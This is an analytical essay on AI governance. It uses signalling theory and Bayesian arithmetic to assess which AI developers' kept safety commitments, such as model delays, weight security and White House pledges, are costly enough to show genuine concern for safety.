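# Which kept AI safety commitments are costly enough to separate trustworthy developers

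## Why keeping a promise can reveal little about a developer

AI safety commitments are public promises that AI developers make about how they will test, secure, release or withhold their models. A promise to publish a policy document costs little to keep, while other promises can cost a company months of revenue or a large customer. Governments, customers and competitors often treat a record of kept promises as a reason to trust a developer. That record is weak evidence if a company with no real concern for safety would have kept the same promises. Signalling theory, a branch of economics and political science, studies how one party can convince another of something that the other cannot check directly.

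The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asks outside experts to grade companies on safety for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers nine leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in Europe.

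Most of the written commitments are in documents called frontier safety frameworks or policies. Companies began to publish them in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Eleven include measures to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. All twelve include safeguards on deployment. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development of a model.

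Developers also make promises and decisions outside these documents. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in October 2026, he cited visible sacrifices. Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). His examples fit the theory, since an act that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence of trustworthiness.

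### What outsiders can observe

To learn about a developer from a promise, an outsider needs to know whether the developer kept it and why. Often it is unclear whether the promise was kept at all. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviewers because customers, governments and the public frequently cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria but acknowledged that published documents alone could not show whether companies keep their commitments in practice. Asking the companies helps only partly. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute sent a survey to all nine developers in its index; five completed it, and Alibaba, xAI,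 DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a developer knows far more about its systems than outsiders do and has incentives to cut corners. Evidence that would settle a doubt may also expose trade secrets, private data or security arrangements, so even an honest company has reason to withhold it. Brundage uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that claims about cars are already difficult to verify, and a car is a much narrower technology than a general-purpose AI model. He also argues that the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies had not achieved credibility, citing continued public distrust and policymakers' interest in going further.

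Better inspection could establish what a company did, but not why. A developer that delays a model may fear what criminals would do with it, but it may also want publicity, lack computing power or have been warned by its lawyers. The motive matters because outsiders want to predict what the company will do later, when safety conflicts with profit and nobody is watching. It matters to rivals too because, as Brundage argues, a company that can be confident its competitors take precautions has less reason to skimp on its own.

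Executives' public statements also reveal little about a developer. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which made stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual practice. Those reviewers are not neutral. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns, while Mistral objected that the institute's index penalises companies that release their models' weights openly. But a reader who discounts the grades can still accept the narrower point that a company's description of its own motives is weak evidence about them.

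### The committed and the opportunistic developer

Signalling theory models hidden motives by assuming that each actor belongs to one of a few types, and that the actor knows its type but its audience does not. Two types are enough here. A committed developer values safety for its own sake and would pay for it even if nobody noticed. An opportunistic developer keeps a safety commitment only while it benefits from doing so, for instance through a better reputation.

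Opportunistic and committed developers differ in how they act once a promise costs more than it brings in. An opportunistic developer may employ a good safety team, publish careful test results and keep nearly all of its promises for years, because customers like reliable products and scandals are expensive. A committed developer may break some promises because it misjudges a deadline, runs out of money, or comes to believe that a promise it made in 2023 no longer makes anyone safer. It may also be wrong about what safety requires, so commitment is only one part of being trustworthy.

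When both kinds of developer act alike, an outcome called pooling, an audience cannot use the act to tell them apart. In a separating outcome, only the committed developer performs the act, so the act identifies that developer as committed. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) uses the term semi-separating for a third outcome, in which the two types' behaviour overlaps without being identical and an observer gets only partial information about which type a developer is. Most real cases are probably semi-separating.

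A costly signal is an act that conveys information because some kinds of actor would find it too costly. In October 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI companies as well as governments. Its researchers included political, reputational and financial costs, and warned that companies may assess these costs differently from governments.

### Spence's job market

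In the original example, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer cannot observe job applicants' productivity before hiring. Spence argued that education can still sort applicants, even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as it costs the productive ones less, counting time and mental effort as well as money. If it cost everyone the same, applicants facing the same wage offers would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

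Spence worked this out with two groups of workers, a less productive group worth 1 each to the employer and a more productive group worth 2 each. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* of education is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Workers then have two sensible choices, no education or exactly *y*\*, because any other amount adds cost without adding pay.

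- A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, and so stays away if *y*\* is greater than 1.
- A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, and so studies if *y*\* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, for example, after subtracting the cost of the education, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25. Either would get 1 without the education, so only the more productive worker gains from it. The employer's belief proves correct, so the employer has no reason to revise it.

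The same market can also settle into pooling. Suppose 70% of applicants are less productive, and the employer assumes that anyone without a diploma is one of them and that anyone with a diploma is average. The wage is then 1 without a diploma and 1.3, the average productivity, with one. If the diploma costs less productive workers under 0.3, every applicant gets one. Employers keep requiring it even though the requirement, in Spence's words, "conveys no useful information", and they would still assume that an applicant without it was less productive.

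Pooling can also mean that nobody studies. If the employer pays 1.3 to applicants without a diploma, an education requirement of 1.5 no longer attracts even the more productive workers, who would net only 1.25 by meeting it. Similarly, a committed developer could pass up an expensive demonstration of good faith because customers and regulators already trust it well enough.

Later researchers applied Spence's signalling theory to companies. The Nobel Prize organisation's profile, *A. Michael Spence*, gives the example of firms that use dividends to signal their profitability to the stock market. For AI developers, concern for safety corresponds to a worker's productivity, and a kept promise corresponds to the diploma. A published safety framework resembles a diploma that is easy to get if most developers can easily produce one and not having one would look suspicious. The resemblance is closer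 where the law requires a framework. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Because the law carries penalties, even an opportunistic developer has a strong reason to obey it.

Spence's model fits AI developers imperfectly. It describes a market with many applicants, who each appear too rarely for building a reputation to be worthwhile. Frontier developers are few and repeatedly face the same regulators, customers and journalists. This gives an opportunistic developer an extra reason to keep promises it would otherwise drop, which pushes the outcome towards pooling. In Spence's model, the employer learns after hiring how productive each worker is, and corrects mistaken beliefs in the next round. Outsiders may never learn a developer's type, or may learn it only when a promise fails at a moment that matters. Spence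 also noted that education might be a signal for some jobs and useless for others. Similarly, a company that keeps an expensive promise about privacy may have shown little about how it would handle a model able to help with weapons.

### How much a kept promise should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, quantifies these ideas. Suppose an observer's prior, the estimate before the evidence arrives, is 30% that a given developer is committed and 70% that it is opportunistic. Suppose also that committed developers keep a certain easy promise 95% of the time and opportunistic developers keep it 90% of the time.

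In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 300 are committed and 700 are opportunistic. Of the committed developers, 285 keep the promise and 15 break it. Of the opportunistic ones, 630 keep it and 70 break it. Since 285 of the 915 developers who keep the promise are committed, seeing a developer keep it raises the estimated chance that the developer is committed from 30% to about 31%. Seeing a developer break it lowers the estimate to about 18%, since 15 of the 85 who break it are committed.

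Odds make the calculation shorter. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7. To revise the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, the probability that a committed developer would act this way divided by the probability that an opportunistic one would:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For the promise that is easy to keep, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so keeping it barely changes the odds that the developer is trustworthy. A ratio of exactly 1 is complete pooling, where both types of developer are equally likely to perform the act. With complete separation, the ratio would be infinite because no opportunistic developer would perform the act.

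Next take a promise that is costly to keep, which committed developers keep 60% of the time and opportunistic developers only 10% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 6, so odds of 3 to 7 that a developer is committed become 18 to 7, a probability of about 72%. Committed developers break this promise much more often than the less costly one, but keeping it is far stronger evidence of commitment because so few opportunistic developers do.

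| What the observer sees | Committed developers who do this | Opportunistic developers who do this | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap promise kept | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
| Cheap promise broken | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 18% |
| Costly promise kept | 60% | 10% | 6.00 | 72% |
| Costly promise broken | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 16% |

Keeping the cheap promise raises the estimate that a developer is trustworthy by about one percentage point, while breaking it lowers the estimate by about twelve. Trustworthy developers keep it 95% of the time and untrustworthy ones 90%, so both types are almost equally likely to keep it, but untrustworthy developers are twice as likely to break it. More generally, the possible revisions, weighted by their probability, must average to zero, or the observer should have started from a different estimate. Developers in the example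 keep the cheap promise 91.5% of the time, so the frequent rise must be much smaller than the rare fall. Only a quarter of developers keep the costly promise, and the estimate rises 42 points for those that do and falls 14 for the rest.

A developer with a clean record on promises that are easy to keep has therefore shown mainly that it is not careless or openly indifferent. A lapse is stronger evidence than a clean record, but it falls well short of proof, because at 18% the developer could still easily be a committed one that made a mistake. If broken promises came mostly from staff turnover or muddled paperwork, which affect both types of developer equally, the ratio for a broken promise would also move towards 1, and a lapse would be no more informative than a clean record.

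People who disagree about the starting point can still use the same ratios. Someone who begins at 10% would move to about 10.5% after the developer keeps the easy promise and to 40% after it keeps the costly one. Someone who begins at 60% would move to about 61% and 90%. The costly promise raises both estimates by 30 percentage points, while the easy one barely changes them. In both cases, the two people remain about 50 points apart.

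All of these percentages are illustrative. Nobody has a sample of developers whose true types are known, so nobody can count how often each type keeps a given promise. An observer has to estimate the likelihoods from what keeping the promise cost the company, what the company gained, and how large the cost would have to be before an opportunistic developer stopped imitating a committed one.

### Mixed and changing developers

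A developer's executives, researchers, salespeople and investors want different things, and a decision to hold back a model may reflect who won that particular argument. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes such a company, crediting Anthropic with actions he greatly appreciates, some of them taken at substantial cost, and finding others deeply disappointing. Treating the company as purely one type or the other would lose much of what is interesting about that record. "30% committed" is better read as a rough chance that, when a promise becomes expensive, the people with the power to decide will put safety first.

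That chance can change over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the type shift problem. Formal models of signalling usually assume that an actor's type stays fixed, but in reality decision-makers are replaced and the aims of those who remain change. A signal that would be convincing from an actor of fixed type may therefore fail to convince. The paper is about whether the United States could reassure rival states that it would not abuse very powerful AI, but companies also change leaders and gain new investors and competitors.

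Patell and Guest add a related difficulty, the power shift problem. How an actor behaves under today's constraints may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power, and a penalty that looks large now may look trivial beside what the actor could gain later. A developer would face a comparable change if it had a model so valuable that the revenue it gave up to keep an earlier promise seemed small. An observer who put a company at 72% after one expensive act should move that figure back towards the prior as the management changes and the stakes grow, unless the company provides newer evidence through a similarly expensive act.

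## How large the cost must be before an opportunist stops imitating

A company can profit from keeping an expensive promise, because doing so may win customers or prevent a lawsuit. An opportunistic developer will imitate a trustworthy one by keeping the same promise as long as these gains cover the cost. Four amounts of money are enough to calculate the cost at which it stops.

- *c* is the cost of keeping the commitment, such as the revenue a company gives up by delaying a model.
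- *T* is the value of outsiders' trust: how much better off the company is when outsiders conclude that it is committed than when they conclude that it is opportunistic.
- *b* is the sum of the other private gains, which the company collects whatever anyone thinks of its motives. Lower legal risk is one example.
- *v* is what a committed developer would pay for the added safety even if nobody noticed.

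An opportunistic developer ignores *v*, so it keeps the commitment if *c* is at most *T* + *b*. A committed developer keeps it if *c* is at most *T* + *b* + *v*. The act separates the two only when

*T* + *b* < *c* ≤ *T* + *b* + *v*

Only the trustworthy developer keeps the commitment when its net cost, *c* − *T* − *b*, is above zero and no greater than *v*. Both developers keep it if the net cost is lower, and neither does if it is higher.

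In Spence's job market, productive workers got the diploma because studying cost them less. A committed developer and an opportunist face the same cost, but the committed one will accept a higher cost because it gets something it values in return. There is also an upper limit. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a cost can keep a signal honest only if it does not overburden honest senders. A developer that would not ruin itself to keep a promise may still be committed.

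Suppose trust is worth $2 billion, the other private gains come to $0.5 billion, and a committed developer values the added safety at $3 billion. The opportunistic developer will then pay up to $2.5 billion and the committed one up to $5.5 billion.

| Cost of keeping the commitment | Opportunistic developer's gain or loss | Committed developer's gain or loss | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | +$1.5bn | +$4.5bn | Both |
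| $4bn | −$1.5bn | +$1.5bn | Only the committed developer |
| $6bn | −$3.5bn | −$0.5bn | Neither |

An observer can learn little from the size of a sacrifice without knowing what the company got for it. If the $4 billion act also spared the company $2 billion in legal claims, the window would move up to between $4.5 billion and $7.5 billion, and an opportunistic developer would perform the act too. The window is always as wide as *v*, the value the developer places on the added safety. Without the legal savings, a developer that valued the added safety at only $100 million could distinguish itself only at a cost between $2.5 billion and $2.6 billion, and no outsider can measure these quantities that finely.

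Outsiders can only guess at *T* and *b*, so the boundary is uncertain. Suppose that *T* + *b* varies evenly from $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion across developers of both types, and that *v* is $3 billion for every committed developer. All committed developers would keep a $4 billion commitment, but so would one in six opportunistic developers, those for whom *T* + *b* is at least $4 billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which would raise the estimated probability that a developer is committed from 30% to 72%. If the commitment cost $3 billion, half of the opportunistic developers would keep it, and the estimate would rise only to 46%.

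### Trust that pays off later

The $2 billion might represent ordinary business, such as contracts with cautious customers. Trust could be worth far more at some later date. Imagine that a government will one day choose a company to run a very powerful model with little supervision, and that the winner could make $100 billion by dropping its safeguards afterwards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that trust decides who wins. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a dollar at that later date is worth 90 cents today. The value of trust is then

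*T* = 0.9 × 0.10 × $100bn = $9bn

This excludes the ordinary business. With the other $0.5 billion of private gains, an opportunistic developer would now pay up to $9.5 billion to look committed. A $5 billion sacrifice separated the two types when trust was worth $2 billion, but it no longer separates them.

A larger sacrifice would separate the two developers if the committed one could also earn the $100 billion honestly. Trust would then be worth $9 billion to it too, and any cost between $9.5 billion and $12.5 billion would work. If the only way to collect the money is to betray the people who trusted the company, a committed developer does not want it. The most it would sacrifice stays at $5.5 billion, well below the opportunist's limit. No sacrifice of any size would then single out the committed developer, and only an opportunist would sacrifice $7 billion.

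The same arithmetic shows how far a given sacrifice can reach. If the prize is the only reason to seek trust, a $5 billion act with $0.5 billion of other gains is too expensive for an opportunist only when the prize is below

($5bn − $0.5bn) ÷ (0.9 × 0.10) = $50bn

If a company makes this sacrifice, an observer can rule out that it is merely building trust for a later betrayal worth $40 billion, but not for one worth $100 billion. If trust had a 20% chance of deciding the outcome, the largest betrayal the observer could rule out would fall to $25 billion. This is the power shift problem. A company can sacrifice only what it can afford today, so its past restraint is better evidence about next year's release than about a decision with a hundred times as much money at stake.

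### Four ways to bear a cost

Costs also differ in when the company incurs them and whether it can avoid them by keeping its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of how states make threats credible, Quek (2020) combines these distinctions into four mechanisms. The examples in the table apply them to AI developers.

| | The company pays whatever it does later | What the company pays depends on whether it keeps its word |
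|---|---|---|
| It pays at the time | Sunk cost: revenue lost by delaying a model | Reducible cost: a deposit that it recovers by keeping its promise |
| It pays later | Installment cost: fees under a long contract with an outside tester | Tying hands: a penalty, or a damaged reputation, if it breaks its promise |

One act often combines several mechanisms. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for a NATO base, is an installment cost. Unlike a sunk cost, a promised future payment may never be made. A developer that promises years of funding for safety research may therefore need to tie its hands as well, for example by signing a contract that is expensive to leave.

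Quek also tested how people react to each kind of cost, in a December 2017 experiment with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly.

| Mechanism | Average rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
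|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost improved credibility only when the country could recover it by following through. For the other mechanisms, a low cost did no better than none, perhaps because it suggested that the country was unwilling to pay more. High sunk costs and high penalties both raised the ratings, but the rise for installment costs over a free threat was too small to rule out chance. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable because the wording must have mattered. A free threat is much the same under all four mechanisms, but its rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The experiment also measured only what an audience believes, which may be wrong.

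Patell and Guest built a formal game for each of the four mechanisms to find out when the audience would be right. In each game, one state is about to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. That state is either restrained or aggressive, and only an aggressive state would benefit from using the advantage to dominate its rival. It sends a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which both sides would prefer to avoid.

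Suppose war costs each side 10 and domination is worth 50 to an aggressive state. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained state will accept a cost of at most 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state will accept up to 60, because peace saves it 10 and lets it collect the 50 later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state from signaling therefore also deters the restrained one, as with the $100 billion prize, and the same is true of installment costs.

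Tying hands works differently, because a state incurs the penalty only if it uses its advantage against the rival. An aggressive state can make the promise and decide later whether to break it, so in the basic game the promise does not reveal whether a state is aggressive. But if the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive state gains nothing by breaking the promise, so the rival is safe without knowing which type it faces. Patell and Guest find that tying hands separates the types only if an aggressive state prefers immediate war to leaving its advantage unused, for instance because it fears that the rival will catch up. In the example, separation also requires a penalty of at least 60.

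Reducible costs can likewise make both types keep the commitment if the deposit is large enough, and they separate the types only under a similar extra condition. In one version that Patell and Guest discuss, the United States would house AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over. It could use the chips remotely but would risk losing them if it broke its commitment. A deposit with a return date is weaker, since an opportunist that posted a two-year bond could wait until the third year, when it has its money back, to break its commitment.

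Companies' signals are more informative than those of the states in these games, for two reasons. First, a company remains subject to courts and regulators, so a penalty for breaking its word keeps some force. Second, a restrained state in the games gains only its rival's trust from a sunk cost, while a committed developer that holds back a dangerous model also gets a safer outcome, which it values at *v*. Without *v* there would be no separating window. If developers could signal only by burning money, both types would burn up to $2 billion, and no more, for trust worth that much. An expensive act that reduces a danger is therefore better evidence than an equally expensive one that doesn't.

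Patell and Guest also model the type shift problem. The rival holds back from war only while the probability of a change for the worse is below its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If domination would be 50 times as bad as war, a chance above 2% undoes the reassurance. The people who rely on an AI developer face a milder version of this problem, because they can usually take precautions that are far less harmful to them than war.

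### When slowing down pays

Some acts that look like sacrifices are profitable, or nearly so, because of how rivals respond. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, whoever caused it. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

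Two of the three economists work at the University of Chicago. Its Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains that, in some circumstances, if one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In those circumstances, even a firm that cares only about profit has a reason to make the commitment. Suppose a delay would cost a company $4 billion in sales if rivals pressed ahead but only $1 billion if they slowed down too. A company that expects its rivals to slow down expects to lose only $1 billion, which an opportunistic developer would also accept.

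A binding promise to go slowly can therefore make the race safer while revealing little about the firm that makes it. The same is true of lobbying for regulation. The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms calling for industry-wide rules aren't necessarily showing public-minded restraint, since common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to match its rivals' speed.

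Firms may hold back even without a binding promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When their technology gets ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium but racing at full speed is not.

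Even an opportunistic developer might pause when facing a disaster that would destroy the company. Restraint is better evidence of trustworthiness when most of the harm would fall on outsiders and the company could expect to survive, because the company's own losses then explain less of the decision and concern for other people has to explain more.

A developer's position in the race matters too. When the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the firm behind keeps racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports broadly similar behaviour in people, with participants who lagged their opponent more inclined to choose unsafe development. A simplified race is only a rough guide to a company's decisions,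 but both results suggest that a pause by a leader is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than the same pause by a company in third place, and that a leader's good behaviour may not last if it falls behind.

### Rich developers and large rewards

The same sum can also burden one company more than another. Giving up $1 billion might leave a small developer unable to fund its next training run, while a lab with a large, profitable parent company, such as Google DeepMind, could draw on its parent's profits. An observer who compares the two sacrifices in dollars may overestimate the richer company's commitment.

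*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses signalling by people who differ in two ways. One is their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it. The other is their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more than that to impress an audience. For an AI developer, the natural action could be what it would spend on safety if nobody rewarded it, and wealth is one source of gaming ability. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

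A formula that Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use makes the effect easy to see. In simplified form, it is

observed action = natural action + (strength of the reward × gaming ability)

Suppose one developer would spend $4 billion on safety without any reward and has a gaming ability of 1, while a richer one would spend $2 billion and has a gaming ability of 4. If the reward has a strength of 0.5, they spend $4.5 billion and $4 billion, so the more safety-minded developer still spends more. If the strength is 1, they spend $5 billion and $6 billion, so the richer developer spends more.

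Outsiders can reduce this distortion by reacting less strongly. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, an audience that keeps adjusting its response to the latest data settles on a strength of 0.7. It would judge people more accurately if it committed to about 0.6, because they would have less reason to game the measure. A government could similarly lower *T* and attract fewer imitators by rewarding kept promises a little less than the evidence seemed to justify, but it would have to do so even when a particular company appeared to deserve more. This restraint is unnecessary under Spence's assumptions, where people differ in only one respect and their actions can reveal it fully.

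Higher stakes do not always make a signal worse. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test, either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the admission exam, which is consistent with wealthier students having paid for preparation. Yet the admission exam scores better predicted how students did at university. Preparation may have reflected effort and interest that also mattered later. A developer that can organise a large safety programme for its reputation may likewise be more competent at safety than one that cannot, though that would not make it committed to safety.

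### What the company expected to lose

The *c* in the inequality is the cost the company expected, because a decision reveals what the people who made it believed at the time. Suppose a company delays a model when it sees a 40% chance of losing a $10 billion contract. Its expected cost is $4 billion, which is inside the original window of $2.5 billion to $5.5 billion. The delay is evidence of commitment even if the customer waits and the company loses nothing. Another company might expect a delay to cost $0.5 billion but then lose $5 billion when a rival unexpectedly releases a better product. That loss doesn't distinguish the company from an opportunistic developer, which could have made the same mistake.

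The same rule applies to gains. Favourable publicity should count against a company only if someone there foresaw it, as a marketing plan written before the announcement would suggest. Internal forecasts, board papers and analysts' estimates from before a decision are better evidence than the final cost. Companies seldom publish such documents, and an executive who describes the expected cost afterwards has a reason to exaggerate it. Quek points out that a signal's credibility depends on perceived costs, so a company can win trust with a sacrifice that only looks large from outside.

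The cost of keeping a promise needs a new estimate each time the promise becomes inconvenient. A pledge that seemed nearly free when a developer made it in 2023 could block a valuable release in 2026. The decision to keep it in 2026 would be the evidence of trustworthiness, because by then the developer would know roughly what it was giving up.

### Caution about one danger

A sacrifice is evidence of concern about the particular danger it addresses. A company that refuses to sell its models to a customer likely to abuse them has shown caution about misuse, but not that it would stop training a profitable model that its own staff were losing the ability to control. It could value protection against misuse at $3 billion and protection against loss of control at almost nothing, perhaps because its leaders regard loss of control as science fiction.

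Rosenstock draws on the philosopher Karen Jones's view that trustworthiness is always relative to a domain. Many people would trust their dentist with their teeth but not with their savings. To be trustworthy in a domain, someone must be competent in it and must treat others' reliance on them as a compelling reason to act as expected. On this account, a large sacrifice may show that a developer responds to other people's reliance without showing that it has the technical skill to keep a model under control.

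Decisions about one danger give some evidence about the other, because the same executives often decide about both, and executives willing to lose money over one are more likely to do so over the other. How much more likely depends on whether they take the other danger seriously, which an observer would have to learn from their decisions about that danger.

### Questions to ask of each case

Whether a sacrifice fell inside the separating window depends on facts about the company and its circumstances. Four questions cover most of these facts.

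1. **What was the net cost?** An observer should estimate what the company expected to lose, then subtract the trust, publicity and other advantages it expected to gain. A rough range is enough if the whole range falls on one side of zero.

2. **Was the restraint forced?** A company that lacks the computing power to serve a model gives up nothing by withholding it. The threat of a penalty has a similar effect. If releasing a model would bring a $3 billion fine, avoiding the fine raises *b* from $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion in the original example, and an opportunistic developer would accept a $4 billion delay.

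3. **Can outsiders verify what happened?** Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more difficulty holding back together when each can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A company that delays a public release while using the model internally may have given up much less than it appears to. Claims about danger need checking as well. According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, rivals may suspect a developer of inflating its warnings, and they find a warning most credible when they are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves.

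4. **Which trait does the act test?** An observer should name the danger that the company paid to reduce and ask how similar it is to the danger in the decision they want to predict. The amounts at stake in the two decisions matter as well.

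## Published frameworks, safety testing and other promises most developers can afford

Most of the safety promises AI developers have made to governments come from two agreements, one with the White House in 2023 and one at the Seoul summit in 2024. These agreements mainly require tests, reports and policy documents. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford these, and some of them help it sell its products. Opportunistic developers are therefore likely to keep such promises almost as often as committed ones.

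### What companies promised the White House

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises:

1. Have staff and outside experts test models for dangerous abilities and ways to misuse them, a practice known as red-teaming.
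2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, for example by paying bounties.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
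8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covers only models more powerful than anything already on the market. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release an untested model without breaking its promise. The version for the September signatories covers any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Companies rarely publish what these activities cost, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue employs 100 people to test models, write reports and run the other programmes, and each of them costs $1 million a year including computing power. The total is $100 million, or 0.5% of revenue. Delaying a release is much more expensive. If a new model would earn $5.2 billion in its first year, each lost week of sales costs about $100 million, as much as the team costs in a year.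 The White House commitments require tests but do not require a company to hold back a model that does badly in them, so a developer can keep the testing promise without delaying a release.

Testing also benefits the developer. The White House text describes red-teaming as essential to building successful products and ensuring public confidence. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies were already doing it. Promising to continue a profitable practice has no net cost, so trustworthy and untrustworthy developers will both keep the promise.

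Protecting model weights can cost far more, because a company may have to isolate its computers, restrict its own researchers' access and accept slower work. But even an opportunistic developer wants to protect its most valuable property. Suppose better security would reduce the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $5 billion in lost business. The security would be worth $500 million to any developer. If the thieves would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, a developer that cared about that harm as much as its own losses would pay up to $2.5 billion. Leaving reputation aside, only spending above $500 million would distinguish it from an opportunist. An outsider could not apply this test without knowing how much security the company had bought.

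### What the companies could show they had done

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 requirements and looked for evidence that each of the sixteen signatories had met them by the end of 2024. A company got a point for a requirement only if its own public documents showed that it had met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and requirement. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

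A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could have done the work without publishing it, since only the sixth commitment required it to publish.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The order at the top means little because OpenAI met 25 requirements and Anthropic 24, and the two scorers had initially disagreed about roughly seven requirements per company.

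Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed. The next table compares their average with that of all sixteen signatories. The costs are rough judgments about what each promise would mean for a large developer.

| Commitment | Likely cost | All sixteen companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Low to moderate | 92% | 100% |
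| Public reports | Low | 64% | 82% |
| Research on risks to society | Whatever the company chooses | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information | Low, unless the information is sensitive | 53% | 88% |
| Red-teaming | Moderate | 35% | 83% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | Low, since much of it is ordinary business | 35% | 50% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Low | 34% | 75% |
| Security of model weights | High | 17% or 23% | 42% |

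Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security because they list Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero in one place and 100% in another. Weight security is the weakest item by either average, and also the most expensive.

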